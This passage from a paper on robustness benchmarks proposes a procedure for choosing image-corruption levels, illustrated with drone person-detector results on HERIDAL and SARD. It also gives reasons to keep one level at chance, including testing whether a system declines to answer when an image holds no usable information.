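The drone detectors show a similar reversal. In muddy water on HERIDAL, RT-DETR is slightly ahead of YOLOv11 at level 2, with a recall of 0.510 against 0.478. At level 3, RT-DETR's recall falls to 0.042, against 0.163 for YOLOv11. The ranking by average precision reverses too, so the fixed threshold isn't the cause. Averaged over the three levels, recall is 0.429 for RT-DETR and 0.436 for YOLOv11, which makes the detectors look interchangeable.

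### A procedure for choosing levels

No benchmark described so far follows all of these steps, but most of them come from existing practice.

1. Check that the correct answer survives. People should compare damaged pictures with the originals at every level, as Mu and Gilmer did for MNIST-C. If the damage changes the answer, correct the labels. The corruption's settings should not depend on the label.

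2. Measure a ceiling with a corruption-trained model. Train a strong model on labelled images at each level and test it on new ones. If it stays near chance, try more data and another kind of model before calling the level impossible. At level 5 of LAION-C, the Vertical Lines distortion passes this test, but Stickers needs further work or a milder setting.

3. State what data learners receive. The rules should say whether a method may train on milder levels, use unlabelled test images or know the type of corruption. YOLOv11's recall at level 3 of low light was zero or 0.188 depending on whether it had trained on milder darkness, and those two results belong in different rankings. The ceiling shows only that the task is solvable. If people recognise the images without practice, that is some evidence that it is also identifiable without labelled examples.

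4. Choose several strengths between floor and ceiling. Run a few existing models of different designs and look for settings that spread them out. With chance at 6% and a ceiling of 90%, suitable levels might be those at which the models average 75%, 55%, 35% and 20%. Steps that are too large miss the informative range. On HERIDAL, RT-DETR's recall falls from 0.792 on clean pictures to zero at the mildest level of low light.

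5. Compute the test size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between accuracies of 40% and 43%, a benchmark needs about 4,200 images per level if each model gets its own sample, and usually fewer if they share the images. Objects in the same picture are not independent. HERIDAL has 337 people in 101 test pictures, and the 95% interval for Faster R-CNN's clean recall of 0.745 runs from 0.664 to 0.829. Treating each person as a separate trial would make it little more than half as wide.

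6. Report each level separately, with chance accuracy and the ceiling beside the scores. If readers need a single number, average over the solvable levels and list them. For detectors, the report should include false alarms. Under strong glare on SARD, Faster R-CNN still found 62.9% of the people, but its false alarms rose from 33 to 655.

The ceiling will need updating as models improve, because a better corruption-trained model may show that a level once set aside is solvable.

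### Reasons to keep one level at chance

A designer may still want a corruption level at which no model can beat chance. It gives the accuracy curve a known endpoint and provides a check on the test itself. If the designer replaces 4,000 pictures from 16 equally frequent classes with pure noise, a model at chance should score between about 5.5% and 7%. A model that scores 10% must be using some other clue to the class, such as noise settings that differ between classes.

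A very hard level also leaves room for better models to improve, which is why LAION-C includes one. Chance-level scores have been misleading before. For example, extra training raised the drone detectors' scores above zero in the dark. But if a corruption-trained model also scores at chance, there may be no room for improvement, in which case waiting for better models will not improve the benchmark.

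The strongest reason to include an impossible level applies to systems that people rely on. When a picture contains no usable information, a system should decline to answer, and an impossible level tests whether it does. The drone detectors cannot decline, and they report that nobody is there. Designers could count how often a system declines at the impossible level and how often it declines on pictures it could have classified correctly. They need both counts because a system that always declines would get a perfect score on the first.
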